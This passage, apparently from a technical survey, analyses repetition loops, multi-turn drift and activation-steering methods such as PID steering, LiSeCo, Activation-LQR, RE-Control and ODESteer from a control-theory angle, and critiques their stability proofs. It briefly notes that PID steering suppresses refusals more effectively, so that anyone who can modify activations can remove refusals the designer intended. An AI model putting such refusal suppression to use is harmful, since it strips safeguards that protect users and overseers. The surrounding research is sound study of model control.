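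The gap tends to grow as a loop repeats. In GPT-2 the smallest gap within a cycle had a median of 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the text and makes a further copy more likely. In most loops the growth levelled off, with a median final gap of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia-160M. When the gap levels off, the model will eventually leave the loop at any temperature above zero, though perhaps not before the text ends. It might never leave if the gap kept growing steadily.

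This leads to a temperature law. Suppose the final gap is Δ and m tokens per cycle offer an exit at that gap. The chance of leaving in one cycle is then about m e^(−Δ/T), and the chance of staying for N cycles is about exp(−N m e^(−Δ/T)). Setting this to one half gives

T½ = Δ / ln(mN / ln 2)

With Δ = 4 and one exit, the model needs a temperature of about 1.5 for an even chance of leaving the loop within 10 cycles, but only 0.55 for an even chance within 1,000. The actual temperatures are lower because many tokens compete. In GPT-2, the median temperature fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The law closely matches the shape of this decline, but only with fitted values of Δ and m that are higher than the measured ones.

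Larger models were harder to get out of a repetition loop. The median temperature needed to leave the loop within 16 cycles rose from 0.43 for Pythia-70M to 0.64 for Pythia-1B. All of these models are small and old, so the numbers may not apply to current ones.

The loops also look like attractors inside the model. Farid compared the final activation at each token with the one a full cycle earlier. In GPT-2, the median difference fell from 51% of the activations' length in the first cycle to 1.3% in the twelfth. It didn't reach zero, probably because the text keeps growing. Farid notes that nobody has yet measured the Lyapunov exponent in token time for ordinary sampled text.

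### Why removing loops was not enough

Raising the temperature ends loops but eventually produces nonsense. Farid classed a text as repetitive if it repeated four-token sequences more often than 95% of human passages do, and as incoherent if it was less predictable to a second model than 90% of human passages. GPT-2 did best at a fixed temperature of 0.8, where 82% of its texts were neither repetitive nor incoherent. At 0.6 and at 0.9, the share was below 25%.

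Farid then tried three controllers on GPT-2:

- One raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. With a base temperature of 0.3, the share of texts that ended in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were now repetitive in a looser way.
- Another deleted the loop, ruled out its first token at that position and sampled again. At a temperature of 0.5 it removed every exact loop, and 91% of the texts were still repetitive.
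- A feedback controller adjusted the temperature after every token, based on the repetition and surprise in the last 32 tokens. It settled near the best temperature from any starting value, but between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, which is no real improvement on the 82% from a fixed temperature.

According to Farid, the controllers change the randomness, but the cause of the repetition remains in the text. In control terms, they act on the noise and not the state. This explanation fits the first and third controllers better than the one that changes the state by deleting the loop. With that controller, the low base temperature may be enough to produce new repetition from the remaining text. Farid proposes acting on the model's internal state instead, for example by adding a steering vector.

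Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, failed in a different way on 18 school mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It solved 61% of them at a temperature of 0.6, but 28% at 0.2 and 22% at 1.0. At 0.2 it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts ran out of tokens. A detector for exact loops would have missed all of these failures, because the model never entered one. The percentages are rough because there were so few problems.

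### Drift over a conversation

Over many turns, a chatbot may gradually stop following its original instructions. Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models' outputs gradually deviate from the earlier context, but *Drift No More?* argues that this drift levels off. It measures drift with D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. D is zero when the probabilities match, and large when the model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under GPT-4.1.

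The paper describes two experiments. In the first, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while new instructions pushed them towards a chattier style. In the second, models played customers with a set goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in a benchmark called τ-bench. In some runs the program restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, and another model rated each reply from 1 to 5. The averages over all turns in τ-bench were:

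| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band, and reminders improved the ratings of all three models. Both findings are useful in practice. But a steady level can still be poor, and an average rating below 3 out of 5 is not reassuring.

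The evidence for an actual restoring force is much weaker. *Drift No More?* fits a line to the change from one turn to the next,

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b D(t)

and interprets a negative slope b as a pull towards the equilibrium −a/b. However, if D were just an independent random number at each turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be close to −1. The fitted slopes for Llama 3.1 70B are −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For this model, the data can't distinguish a restoring force from independent noise.

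For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b is −2.44. Each turn then multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b = −1.44, so the fitted system is unstable, like the room with 12-hour steps. The fit must be wrong, since the measured divergence didn't grow without bound. Reminders lowered this model's estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6, but the 70B model's rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The paper nevertheless describes the downward shift as consistent.

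The theoretical bound has a problem as well. It states that

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

where D* is the equilibrium, λ lies between 0 and 1, ε limits the noise, and δ is the average effect of the reminders. When δ is larger than ε, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, which no distance can be. The bound therefore can't describe the strong reminders that it is supposed to justify.

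Pakniyat starts from the opposite assumption, that errors persist or accumulate, and counts the checkable claims in a text. If each new claim has at least a probability α of being wrong, given that all earlier ones were right, then the probability that M claims are all correct is at most (1 − α)^M. For α = 1% and 100 claims, this bound is about 37%. If each claim also adds at least a fixed amount to the expected error, the expected error grows at least linearly with the number of claims. These results are correct but depend on their assumptions, and Pakniyat leaves estimating the rates for real models to future work. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes could violate the second assumption.

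### Predictions and observations

| Prediction | Description | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens merge as depth increases | Continuous, layer time | Yes in ALBERT and in GPT-2 with random weights; no steady merging in trained GPT-2 |
| Several clusters persist for a very long time | Continuous, layer time | Plausible, but no measurement of their lifetime in a trained model |
| Greedy text ends in a cycle | Discrete, token time | Loops in 37 of 40 runs, far sooner than the theorem requires |
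| The temperature needed to leave a loop falls with the length of the text | Discrete, token time | Yes, in GPT-2 and Pythia |
| Drift settles at a finite level | Discrete, turn time | No runaway in short conversations; weak evidence for a restoring force |

The discrete predictions did better in token time mainly because Farid's escape law uses the actual model's logits, whereas the clustering theorems replace the model's learned matrices with the identity. Discreteness itself contributed little. Geshkovski and colleagues say their results can also be derived in discrete time with the same techniques, but a discrete version with the same simplifications would fit trained GPT-2 no better. The form of the escape law comes from a continuous theory in which random jolts push a particle out of a well. The particle has to climb to the rim, so the well's curvature affects how long it takes. A sampler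 leaves a loop in a single jump, so the law uses the number of available exits instead of the curvature.

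## Feedback: steering methods that measure and correct

Farid's proposal to act on a model's internal state, and not just on its randomness, leaves open how strongly to act. Activation addition uses a fixed strength, so it pushes an activation that already has the desired property as hard as one that lacks it. Several research groups have borrowed engineering controllers that adjust the push according to the error. All of the groups design in discrete time, but only some of their methods base the correction on the text the model is currently processing.

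### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

The rule for the heated room, u = 2 + (20 − x), is *proportional* control, because the extra heating is proportional to the shortfall. When the outdoor temperature fell to 5 °C, this rule let the room settle at about 19.2 °C. It can't hold the room at 20 °C, because the shortfall there is zero, so the rule supplies only 2 degrees per hour while the room loses 3. Raising the gain, the extra heating per degree of shortfall, from 1 to 4 would bring the room to about 19.8 °C, but no finite gain closes the gap completely.

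An *integral* term adds up all past shortfalls and heats in proportion to the sum. The sum keeps growing while the room is too cold, so the room can settle only at 20 °C. The drawback is that the room can overshoot 20 °C before it settles. With an integral gain of 2, it first cools to 19.6 °C, then rises to 20.1 °C and settles at 20 °C.

A *derivative* term responds to how fast the error changes. It reduces the heating while the room is approaching its target, much as a good thermostat switches off early. This is useful when heat arrives with a delay. In discrete time, with e(k) for the error at step k, the full *PID* rule is

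u(k) = Kp e(k) + Ki [e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + Kd [e(k) − e(k−1)]

Suppose the room is 2 degrees too cold now and was 3 degrees too cold an hour ago, and the earlier hourly shortfalls add up to 5. With gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.5, the three terms are 2, 0.5 and −0.5, so the controller adds 2 degrees per hour to the basic heating.

### PID control across the layers

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the PID rule in layer time. The method uses one set of prompts with the desired property and one without it. The error r(k) at layer k is the average activation of the desired set minus that of the undesired set. The PID rule turns r into a vector u(k), which the program multiplies by a strength α and adds to the activation.

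Without the integral and derivative terms, u(k) is a multiple of r(k), as in activation addition, so Nguyen and colleagues interpret that method as a proportional controller. They interpret Mean-AcT the same way. Mean-AcT computes its vectors one layer at a time by steering the undesired examples at one layer, running them through the next, and measuring the remaining difference.

Their analysis approximates the average error by

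e(k+1) = A(k) [e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

where A(k) is the average matrix of derivatives of the layer, also called its *Jacobian*, and w(k) is a disturbance that collects what the average leaves out, such as differences between prompts. Suppose the error is a single number, A = 1, the proportional gain is 0.5 and w is always 0.1. The error then settles at 0.2, where each correction removes 0.1 and the disturbance puts it back. An integral term would remove this remainder.

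The main stability claim is that a bounded disturbance produces only a bounded error, and that the effect of the starting error dies out. For the proportional and integral terms together, the stated condition is

q + M·Ki < 1

where M limits the size of A(k), and q, which must itself be below 1, limits the size of A(k)(1 − Kp). This condition isn't sufficient. Take a layer map that halves the error and flips its sign, so that A = −0.5, and set both gains to 0.1. Then q = 0.45 and M·Ki = 0.05, which satisfies the condition easily, but the error eventually grows by about 3% per layer because the accumulated correction pushes the wrong way. The proof has a sign error, with q + M·Ki where the calculation gives q − M·Ki.

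The condition does guarantee stability in the simplest case, where the error is a single number and A is constant and positive. Nguyen and colleagues report that the layers they studied preserve the sign along the direction of the initial error. That makes the counterexample unlikely in practice, but a proof for high-dimensional activations would need a stronger assumption.

They also claim that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot. The proof assumes that the controllers with and without the term reach the same error and the same accumulated error, but adding the term changes both quantities. With A = 1, Kp = 0.2, Ki = 0.03, no disturbance and a starting error of 1, the error overshoots to −0.32 without a derivative term and to −0.35 with Kd = 0.5. The damping therefore has to be tested by experiment. The derivative term substantially reduced the overshoot in a randomly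 initialised model with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In a search over gains, small values of Kd also undid most of the harm from large values of Ki.

Nguyen and colleagues measured toxicity by having two models continue 1,000 prompts and averaging over ten runs. PID steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama3-8B. Mean-AcT, which lacks the two extra terms, achieved most of this reduction, reaching 0.7% and 1.2%. The remaining difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. PID steering was also slightly better than a plain difference vector at suppressing refusals, so anyone who can modify the activations can use this improvement to suppress refusals the designer intended.

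### Where the measurement takes place

PID steering computes its error from the example prompts before a user types anything. During use, it adds the same vectors to every text. The correction at each layer doesn't depend on the current activation, so the method is open-loop control at that stage.

The calibration uses feedback. In the layer-by-layer version, the program measures the effect of earlier corrections on the example prompts and uses it to compute the next correction. The resulting schedule of corrections is fixed, so it does not adjust when a user's text differs from the examples. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) likewise calls PID steering effectively open-loop.

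Even a correct stability theorem would apply only to the average error over the examples, and an individual activation can be far from the average.

Nguyen and colleagues also classify *directional ablation* as proportional control, but this method passes the test. It removes an activation's component along a chosen direction r of length one:

x ← x − (r·x) r

The method fixes the direction in advance, but the amount it removes depends on the current activation. If r·x is 5, it subtracts 5r, and if r·x is zero, it does nothing. In this sense, this old and simple method is closed-loop, while PID steering, at least in its additive form, is not.

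### The smallest correction that satisfies a limit

Directional ablation always removes the whole component, even when a smaller change would do. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, compute the smallest change that brings a measured score within a chosen range. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*.) For each layer, they train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x of the activation's numbers and converts it into a score, such as the probability that the text is toxic. If the sum exceeds the limit c that corresponds to the highest permitted score, the correction is

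θ = (c − w·x) w / |w|²

and if the score is within the range, the correction is zero. Suppose w = (3, 4), x = (2, 1) and c = 5. The weighted sum is 10, so the activation is over the limit. The correction is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2) and the sum to exactly 5. No shorter vector would achieve this.

Cheng and Amo Alonso first try to minimise the total correction over all layers, taking into account how each layer changes the activation. This problem has no closed-form solution and would require slow calculations for every token, so they drop the layer equations and solve each layer separately. The controller therefore reacts to each activation without accounting for what later layers will do with it.

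The method guarantees that every corrected activation has a permitted probe score, but this alone guarantees little about the text. To extend the guarantee to the text, Cheng and Amo Alonso assume that, for every possible activation, the probe gives exactly the score that the finished output would get. They acknowledge that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

The gap mattered in their experiments, which steered Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B from English to Spanish and used a separate classifier to rate the outputs. On texts like those used to train the probes, the average probability of Spanish was between 91% and 99%. On computer code, it was 89% for Llama and 93% for Mistral but only 29% for Gemma, which often wrote in another Romance language, such as Portuguese. The probes were trained only to separate English from Spanish, so they may well have been unable to detect this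 error. Åström and Murray's warning that feedback brings sensor errors into a system applies here, with the probe as the sensor.

For toxicity and negative sentiment, stricter limits steadily reduced the unwanted outputs, but even extreme limits did not eliminate them. The controller worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and the model sometimes needed several tokens to move away from it.

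### Planning corrections from the last layer backwards

A correction at layer 10 may be unnecessary if layer 11 would have removed the error anyway. *Linear quadratic control*, a standard method since the 1960s, takes this into account. It assumes each step is linear and minimises the sum of the squared errors, weighted by Q, and the squared corrections, weighted by R. Raising R relative to Q makes the corrections smaller but leaves larger errors.

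For a single number with e(k+1) = A e(k) + u(k), the best correction is u(k) = −K e(k). The designer computes the gains backwards from the end. If S is the cost of an error of size one from the next step onwards, then

K = A S / (S + R)

and the cost of an error one step earlier is

Q + A² S R / (S + R)

If A, Q and R are all 1 and the final cost is S = 1, the last gain is 0.5. One step earlier, S is 1.5 and the gain is 0.6, and one step before that, S is 1.6 and the gain is about 0.62. The gain is larger at earlier steps because an uncorrected error there adds to the cost at more steps. If the last layer shrank the error to a tenth by itself (A = 0.1), the last gain would be only 0.05.

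Skifstad and colleagues use the matrix version of this recursion for the layers of a transformer. They calculate each layer's Jacobian at the average activation of the desired examples and compute all the gains once, before the model is used. They also compute a direction v(k) of length one, again from a difference of averages, and choose a target β(k) for the activation's component along it. The target is proportional to the difference between the two averages at that layer, since activations have different sizes at different depths. The correction, which they call Activation-LQR, is

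u(k) = [β(k) − v(k)·z(k)] K(k) v(k)

where z(k) is the current activation of the last token. If the target is 5 and the measured component is 2, the program adds 3K(k)v(k). If the component is 7, the correction changes sign, so the method can also prevent too much of a property. This is closed-loop control, because the program measures z(k) as the model runs. However, it measures only one number per layer. The vector K(k)v(k) is fixed in advance, so the text determines how hard the method pushes and whether it pushes forwards or backwards, but not along which line.

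### How linear the layers are

Gains computed at one average activation are useful for other texts only if a layer has similar Jacobians at different activations. Skifstad and colleagues measured this similarity in Gemma-2-2B by comparing 50 Jacobians per layer. They scored how closely the directions of the Jacobians' largest outputs align, with 1 for perfect alignment. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle. For prompts on the same topic, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers.

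A score of 0.5 is well above that of random matrices but far below the 1 that equal Jacobians would get. The score also doesn't depend on which inputs produce the large outputs. If one Jacobian responded only to the first coordinate of the activation and another only to the second, the score would still be 1 as long as both pushed the output the same way. This test is therefore not enough to justify sharing one set of gains.

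Skifstad and colleagues prove that the distance from a reference path is at most the sum of the starting deviation and the linearisation errors of earlier layers, each multiplied by how much the controlled layers can amplify it. In a second test, which is more relevant to control, the measured distance stayed below this bound at every layer in ten runs of Gemma-2-2B. They estimated the bound's constants from sampled runs, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for every text. The theorem also assumes that the controller responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, while Activation-LQR responds only to the component along v(k).

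This method doesn't require a layer to make only a small change to the activation. A layer can make an activation ten times larger and still be linear, so Farid's measurements are evidence against using an ordinary differential equation but not against this method.

### Results on toxicity and truthfulness

Skifstad and colleagues compared several methods on the same 1,000 toxicity prompts. To separate the effect of live measurement from that of planning, they added a PID controller that uses the same live error as Activation-LQR. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations:

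| Method | Uses the live activation | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| Activation addition | No | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Mean-AcT | No | 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.64 |
| PID steering | No | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID with live error | Yes | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Activation-LQR | Yes | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In this comparison, PID steering's extra terms give it no consistent advantage over Mean-AcT. Live measurement makes little difference on Gemma and Llama but a large one on Qwen, where neither precomputed PID steering nor Mean-AcT works at all. The live and precomputed versions of PID steering also have different targets, so measurement may not explain the whole difference. Activation-LQR does best on all three models, which is evidence that planning across layers helps.

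Activation addition lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 79% to 61%, although it otherwise looks competitive on that model. Activation-LQR lowered the score by less than one point. On Gemma, however, Activation-LQR raised the perplexity of the generated text, as measured by another model, from 9.0 to 12.3, the highest of any method in the comparison.

Skifstad and colleagues measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't score well with true but uninformative answers. Activation-LQR raised this score from 49% to 68% for Gemma-2-2B, from 46% to 64% for Llama-3-8B and from 53% to 76% for Qwen-2.5-14B. On Llama, the PID controller with live error was almost as good, at 63%. The precomputed PID results are hard to use because the paper lists identical figures for Gemma and Llama, to two decimal places, probably through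 a copying error.

The gains in truthfulness came with lower MMLU scores, which fell from 79% to 72% for Qwen-2.5-14B and from 83% to 75% for a version with 32 billion weights. A controller keeps the quantity it measures near the target, but the model's other abilities can decline if the cost function doesn't include them.

### Correcting the model at every token

The methods so far repeat their corrections for each new token, but they plan only across layers. *RE-Control*, an earlier method, plans across successive tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines its state as the key-value cache together with the final layer's output for the newest token, and its control input as a vector added to this state.

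A *reward model*, which imitates human ratings, can score a finished answer but not half a sentence. Kong and colleagues therefore train a *value function* V, a network of two or three layers that predicts the final reward from the current state. The training uses the *Bellman equation*:

V(s(t)) = the average of V(s(t+1)) over possible next tokens, while the answer is unfinished

V(s(t)) = the reward, when the answer is complete

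If an unfinished answer has an even chance of ending with a reward of 1 or 0, its value is 0.5. If the next token raises the chance of a reward of 1 to 90%, the value rises to 0.9. A controller can therefore use the value function as a substitute for the final reward, which is not yet available mid-sentence.

At each token, the program starts with u = 0 and repeats the update

u ← u + α ∇V(s + u)

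a chosen number of times, where the gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest. It then picks the next token from the modified state. This is feedback from the current state, but the planning has a limit. V predicts the reward on the assumption that the original model writes the rest of the answer without any control. In the experiments, Kong and colleagues also modified only the output of the last layer. Such a change affects the choice of the next token and leaves the stored keys and values alone, so it influences later text only through that token.

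Kong and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each model answer was better than the preferred answer in a data set on helpfulness and harmlessness. For Vicuna-7B, the share of better answers was 58% without steering, 64% with a fixed steering vector and 76% with RE-Control. RE-Control also beat the fixed vector by 5 to 14 percentage points on the other models and data sets. Controlled decoding, which scores candidate tokens with a separate reward predictor, reached 75%, which is not clearly different from RE-Control's result given only 300 prompts. However, it took 32 hours to run the test, while RE-Control took less than one hour.

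The method is sensitive to the size and number of the gradient steps. When it took too many steps, the coherence and diversity of the text fell almost to zero. The value function is reliable only near the states on which it was trained, and taking many steps moves the state away from them. Maximising a learned score generally carries this risk.

Later work changes both the training and the goal. In *Pref-CTRL* (2026), Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi train the value function on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They report that their method consistently outperforms RE-Control and matches DPO, a common fine-tuning method, but the step size and number of steps still need careful tuning. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) steers towards a chosen level of a property instead of maximising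 it, so the controller can stop once it reaches that level. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) replaces the token-by-token correction with Langevin sampling, which combines gradient steps with random noise.

### What continuous time would have added

Nguyen and colleagues write down a continuous version of PID steering, but its velocity is just the layer's output minus its input, which exists for any map, and their stability analysis uses only the discrete equations. A real continuous model could help transfer gains between models of different depth. If twice as many layers covered the same path, each would need about half the correction. But the continuous model would miss an upper limit on the gains. With A = 1 and no disturbance, proportional control in discrete time diverges for any gain above 2, whereas its continuous counterpart is stable for every positive gain.

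Continuous time would add little to Cheng and Amo Alonso's controller, because it solves a separate problem at each layer and there is nothing to correct between layers. A continuous version would limit how fast the score may approach its boundary, which is the idea behind barrier functions.

Linear quadratic control has a continuous form, in which a differential equation for S replaces the backward recursion. To use it, Skifstad and colleagues would have to solve that equation numerically in small steps. Treating the layers as a continuous flow would also add to the error they already have from linearisation. The discrete recursion avoids this added error because it works with the layers directly.

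RE-Control is the one case where a continuous description would help with a practical problem. The description fits the gradient updates at a single token, not the sequence of tokens. These updates are Euler steps for du/dt = ∇V(s + u), where t is steering time. Ten steps of size 0.1 and twenty steps of size 0.05 cover the same total steering time, and comparing their outputs separates two causes of bad text that trial-and-error tuning of the step size and number of steps doesn't. If the smaller steps give better text, the larger ones were too coarse. If both give the same bad text, the steps were accurate and the method followed the value function too far.

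## Steering written as a differential equation

Several methods from 2026 move an activation along the solution of a differential equation in steering time. For example, a program might pause the model after layer 14, move the newest token's activation in ten small steps, and pass only the final activation to layer 15.

These methods don't require the model itself to obey a differential equation, because the model computes no layers and generates no tokens while the activation moves. The strong stretching that Farid measured in Pythia's layers therefore doesn't rule them out.

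Writing activation addition with a fixed vector v as a differential equation does not change the result. Ten additions of 0.4v give the same result as one addition of 4v, so a single Euler step is exact. The number of steps can matter only if the velocity depends on the activation or on the steering time.

### A score that supplies the direction

In Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *ODESteer*, the velocity comes from a score. The method starts from activations recorded on good examples, such as true answers, and bad ones, such as false answers. If p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of the two groups, the score of an activation a is

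h(a) = log [p₊(a) / p₋(a)]

An activation that is twice as common among good examples as among bad ones has a score of log 2, or about 0.69. The score is negative where bad examples are more common. Steering moves the activation along the gradient ∇h, the direction in which the score rises fastest.

The familiar difference-in-means vector is a special case. Assume that both groups follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₊ and μ₋ and a variance of 1 in every direction, with no correlations. The logarithm of each density is then −½|a − μ|² plus a constant. The constants are equal and cancel, which leaves

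h(a) = ½|a − μ₋|² − ½|a − μ₊|²

∇h(a) = (a − μ₋) − (a − μ₊) = μ₊ − μ₋

The direction does not depend on the activation a. A linear probe trained by logistic regression also gives a fixed direction, because its estimate of h is a weighted sum θ·a plus a constant, and the gradient of that estimate is θ. RE-Control's value function also fits this scheme if h is defined as the predicted reward minus a threshold.

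A fixed direction can miss a real difference between the groups. Take activations with a single number, and suppose that both groups have a mean of 0 but the good ones have a standard deviation of 1 and the bad ones of 2. The difference in means is zero, so it gives no direction at all. The score is

h(a) = 0.69 − (3/8) a²

and its gradient points towards 0 from both sides, where good examples are relatively more common.

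### Following the score in steps

Zhao and colleagues estimate h with a classifier that can represent such curved scores. They scale each activation to length one, compute 8,000 random features that approximate its polynomial terms up to degree two, and fit a logistic regression to them. Training therefore needs only standard statistical software. The differential equation is

da/dt = ∇h(a) / |∇h(a)|

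Dividing by the gradient's length fixes the speed at 1, so the steering time T equals the length of the path. For every new token, the program solves the equation at one layer with ten Euler steps of length T/10. Suitable values of T were 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B, 4 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B.

In the one-number example with T = 4, suppose the activation starts at a = 1.8, where the score is −0.52. A single step of length 4 overshoots to −2.2 and lowers the score to −1.12. Ten steps of 0.4 bring the activation to 0.2 by the fourth step, after which it alternates between −0.2 and 0.2, and the final score is about 0.68. The small steps help because the direction reverses at 0, and a single step uses only the direction at the starting point.

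Zhao and colleagues describe the repeated evaluation of the gradient as feedback control. Unlike PID steering, whose vectors are fixed in advance, ODESteer measures the current activation, but so does a single nonlinear step. Nothing disturbs the activation between ODESteer's ten steps, so the whole path can be computed from the starting point alone. The extra steps correct the error the solver makes by moving in straight lines, and don't respond to anything the model does.

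### Where the improvement comes from

On TruthfulQA, ODESteer had the best combined score for truthful and informative answers on all four models tested. It raised the score from 39.3% to 59.9% for Mistral-7B and from 45.0% to 63.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing method, which rotates activations, reached 50.4% and 57.0% on those models. On Qwen2.5-7B the gain was much smaller, from 65.9% to 70.7%. Generation was about 7% slower on Llama, and accuracy on MMLU fell by less than a point.

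An ablation separates the two changes from a linear probe. The middle column uses the nonlinear score but takes only one step:

| | Linear probe | One nonlinear step | Full solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative, Falcon-7B | 34.7% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Truthful and informative, Mistral-7B | 46.4% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Truthful and informative, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| Toxicity, Falcon-7B | 0.243 | 0.199 | 0.188 |
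| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 0.165 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.116 |
| Preferred to the unsteered answer, Falcon-7B | 50.5% | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Preferred to the unsteered answer, Mistral-7B | 51.8% | 54.1% | 56.1% |
| Preferred to the unsteered answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 56.6% | 58.2% |

For truthfulness and toxicity, the nonlinear score accounts for at least 80% of the gain over the linear probe, and integration adds little. Integration contributes a larger share of the gain for helpfulness (the last three rows), where a reward model compares the answers. However, if the printed deviations are fractions, as they appear to be, those differences of about two points are no larger than the variation between runs.

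Two further tests support this. Increasing the number of steps from 1 to 20 improved truthfulness slightly at first and then made no difference. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a much more accurate solver, scored between 0.1 and 0.6 points higher than Euler's method. The direction evidently changes little along these paths, so the overshoot in the one-number example is not typical of them. Choosing the direction separately for each activation matters most, and this doesn't require a differential equation.

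The advantage over simpler methods may also be smaller than the original comparison suggests. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, ran ODESteer again alongside a difference-in-means vector:

| Truthful and informative | Difference in means, original test | ODESteer, original test | Difference in means, repeat | ODESteer, repeat |
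|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 35.0% | 42.2% | 37.9% | 32.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9% | 59.9% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

ODESteer's 14-point lead on Mistral shrank to 2 points in the repeat, mainly because the difference-in-means vector did much better. One possible reason is that the repeat applied this vector more strongly. It probably used a much greater strength in the toxicity test on Falcon, where the vector raised perplexity to 76, compared with 16 in the original. ODESteer kept a clear lead in reducing toxicity on Mistral and Llama, but not on Falcon or Qwen2.5-7B.

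### Whether the activation reaches the safe set

Zhao and colleagues treat h as a barrier function and define the safe set as the activations where h is at least zero. Their Proposition 1 states that if dh/dt is positive everywhere, every trajectory eventually enters the safe set and stays there. This condition does guarantee that a trajectory stays in the safe set once it enters, because h only increases, but it doesn't guarantee that the trajectory enters.

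Take an activation with two coordinates, the score h = y, and the velocity

dx/dt = 1, dy/dt = e^(−x)

The score rises everywhere, since e^(−x) is always positive. From the starting point (0, −2), the solution is x = t and y = −1 − e^(−t). The score rises from −2 toward −1 but never reaches zero, because its rate of increase shrinks too quickly.

The velocity in this example is not the gradient of the score, but ODESteer's own rule can fail in the same way. With h = y² − 1 − e^(−x), an activation that starts at (0, 0) moves along the x-axis forever, and its score again rises from −2 towards −1. This path is exceptional, since an activation with any nonzero y would eventually reach the safe set, but it is still a counterexample to a claim about every trajectory.

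A lower bound on the rate repairs the proposition. If dh/dt is at least some constant c > 0 wherever h is negative, and the solution continues for long enough, the activation enters the safe set within a time of −h(0)/c. (Barrier conditions for systems with a control input also set a minimum rate, which can depend on h.)

For ODESteer, dh/dt equals |∇h|, the steepness of the score. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is positive "almost everywhere", which is weaker than their proposition requires. The steepness is zero at any peak of the score, such as a = 0 in the one-number example. That peak is harmless because its score is positive, but an activation could stop at a peak with a negative score. Peaks may be unavoidable. If h includes the initial scaling to length one, it depends only on the activation's direction, and a smooth function of direction always has a highest point.

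The repaired condition can fail even when the steering time is finite. On a finite path without stationary points, the steepness has a positive minimum c, but c·T must also be at least −h(0). An activation with a score of −2 needs an average steepness of at least 0.4 to reach zero by T = 5. In the first counterexample, the score is still about −1.007 at T = 5. Training the classifier doesn't ensure that the score is steep enough.

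Steering stops at T, so a simpler safeguard is to compute h at the end point and check whether it is positive. Zhao and colleagues plotted the score along the paths of 100 activations from false answers and found that it rose consistently. In practice, such measurements are more useful than the proposition.

Even a correct version of the proposition would apply only while the steering equation is running. After time T, the remaining layers transform the activation, and the model sets the starting activation for the next token. A positive score also means only that a classifier trained on good and bad examples finds the activation more similar to the good ones.

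This becomes a problem when users ask about something else. Dalili and colleagues fitted several methods to TruthfulQA and found that some of them substantially lowered accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics. They added a gate that weakens steering for prompts unlike the examples. For instance, if the gate starts to close at the 90th percentile of unfamiliarity, a prompt at the 95th percentile gets half the usual steering. A simple version of the gate kept Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on both subjects close to normal with each of four steering methods, including ODESteer, but it also lowered truthfulness by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

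Dalili and colleagues also move activations along a differential equation, but they derive it from a *Schrödinger bridge*, the random process that turns the bad distribution into the good one while departing as little as possible from Brownian motion. The gradient of the log-ratio h then appears as a limiting case. This derivation gives a reason for using the log-ratio, which *ODESteer* does not, but Dalili and colleagues note that it doesn't prove their practical steering rule optimal.

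### Learning the velocity from text

ODESteer needs good and bad examples for each property and a new classifier every time. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, instead train one network to supply the velocity for any concept that a user describes in words. Their method, *flow-based activation steering*, follows

da/dt = v(a, t, c)

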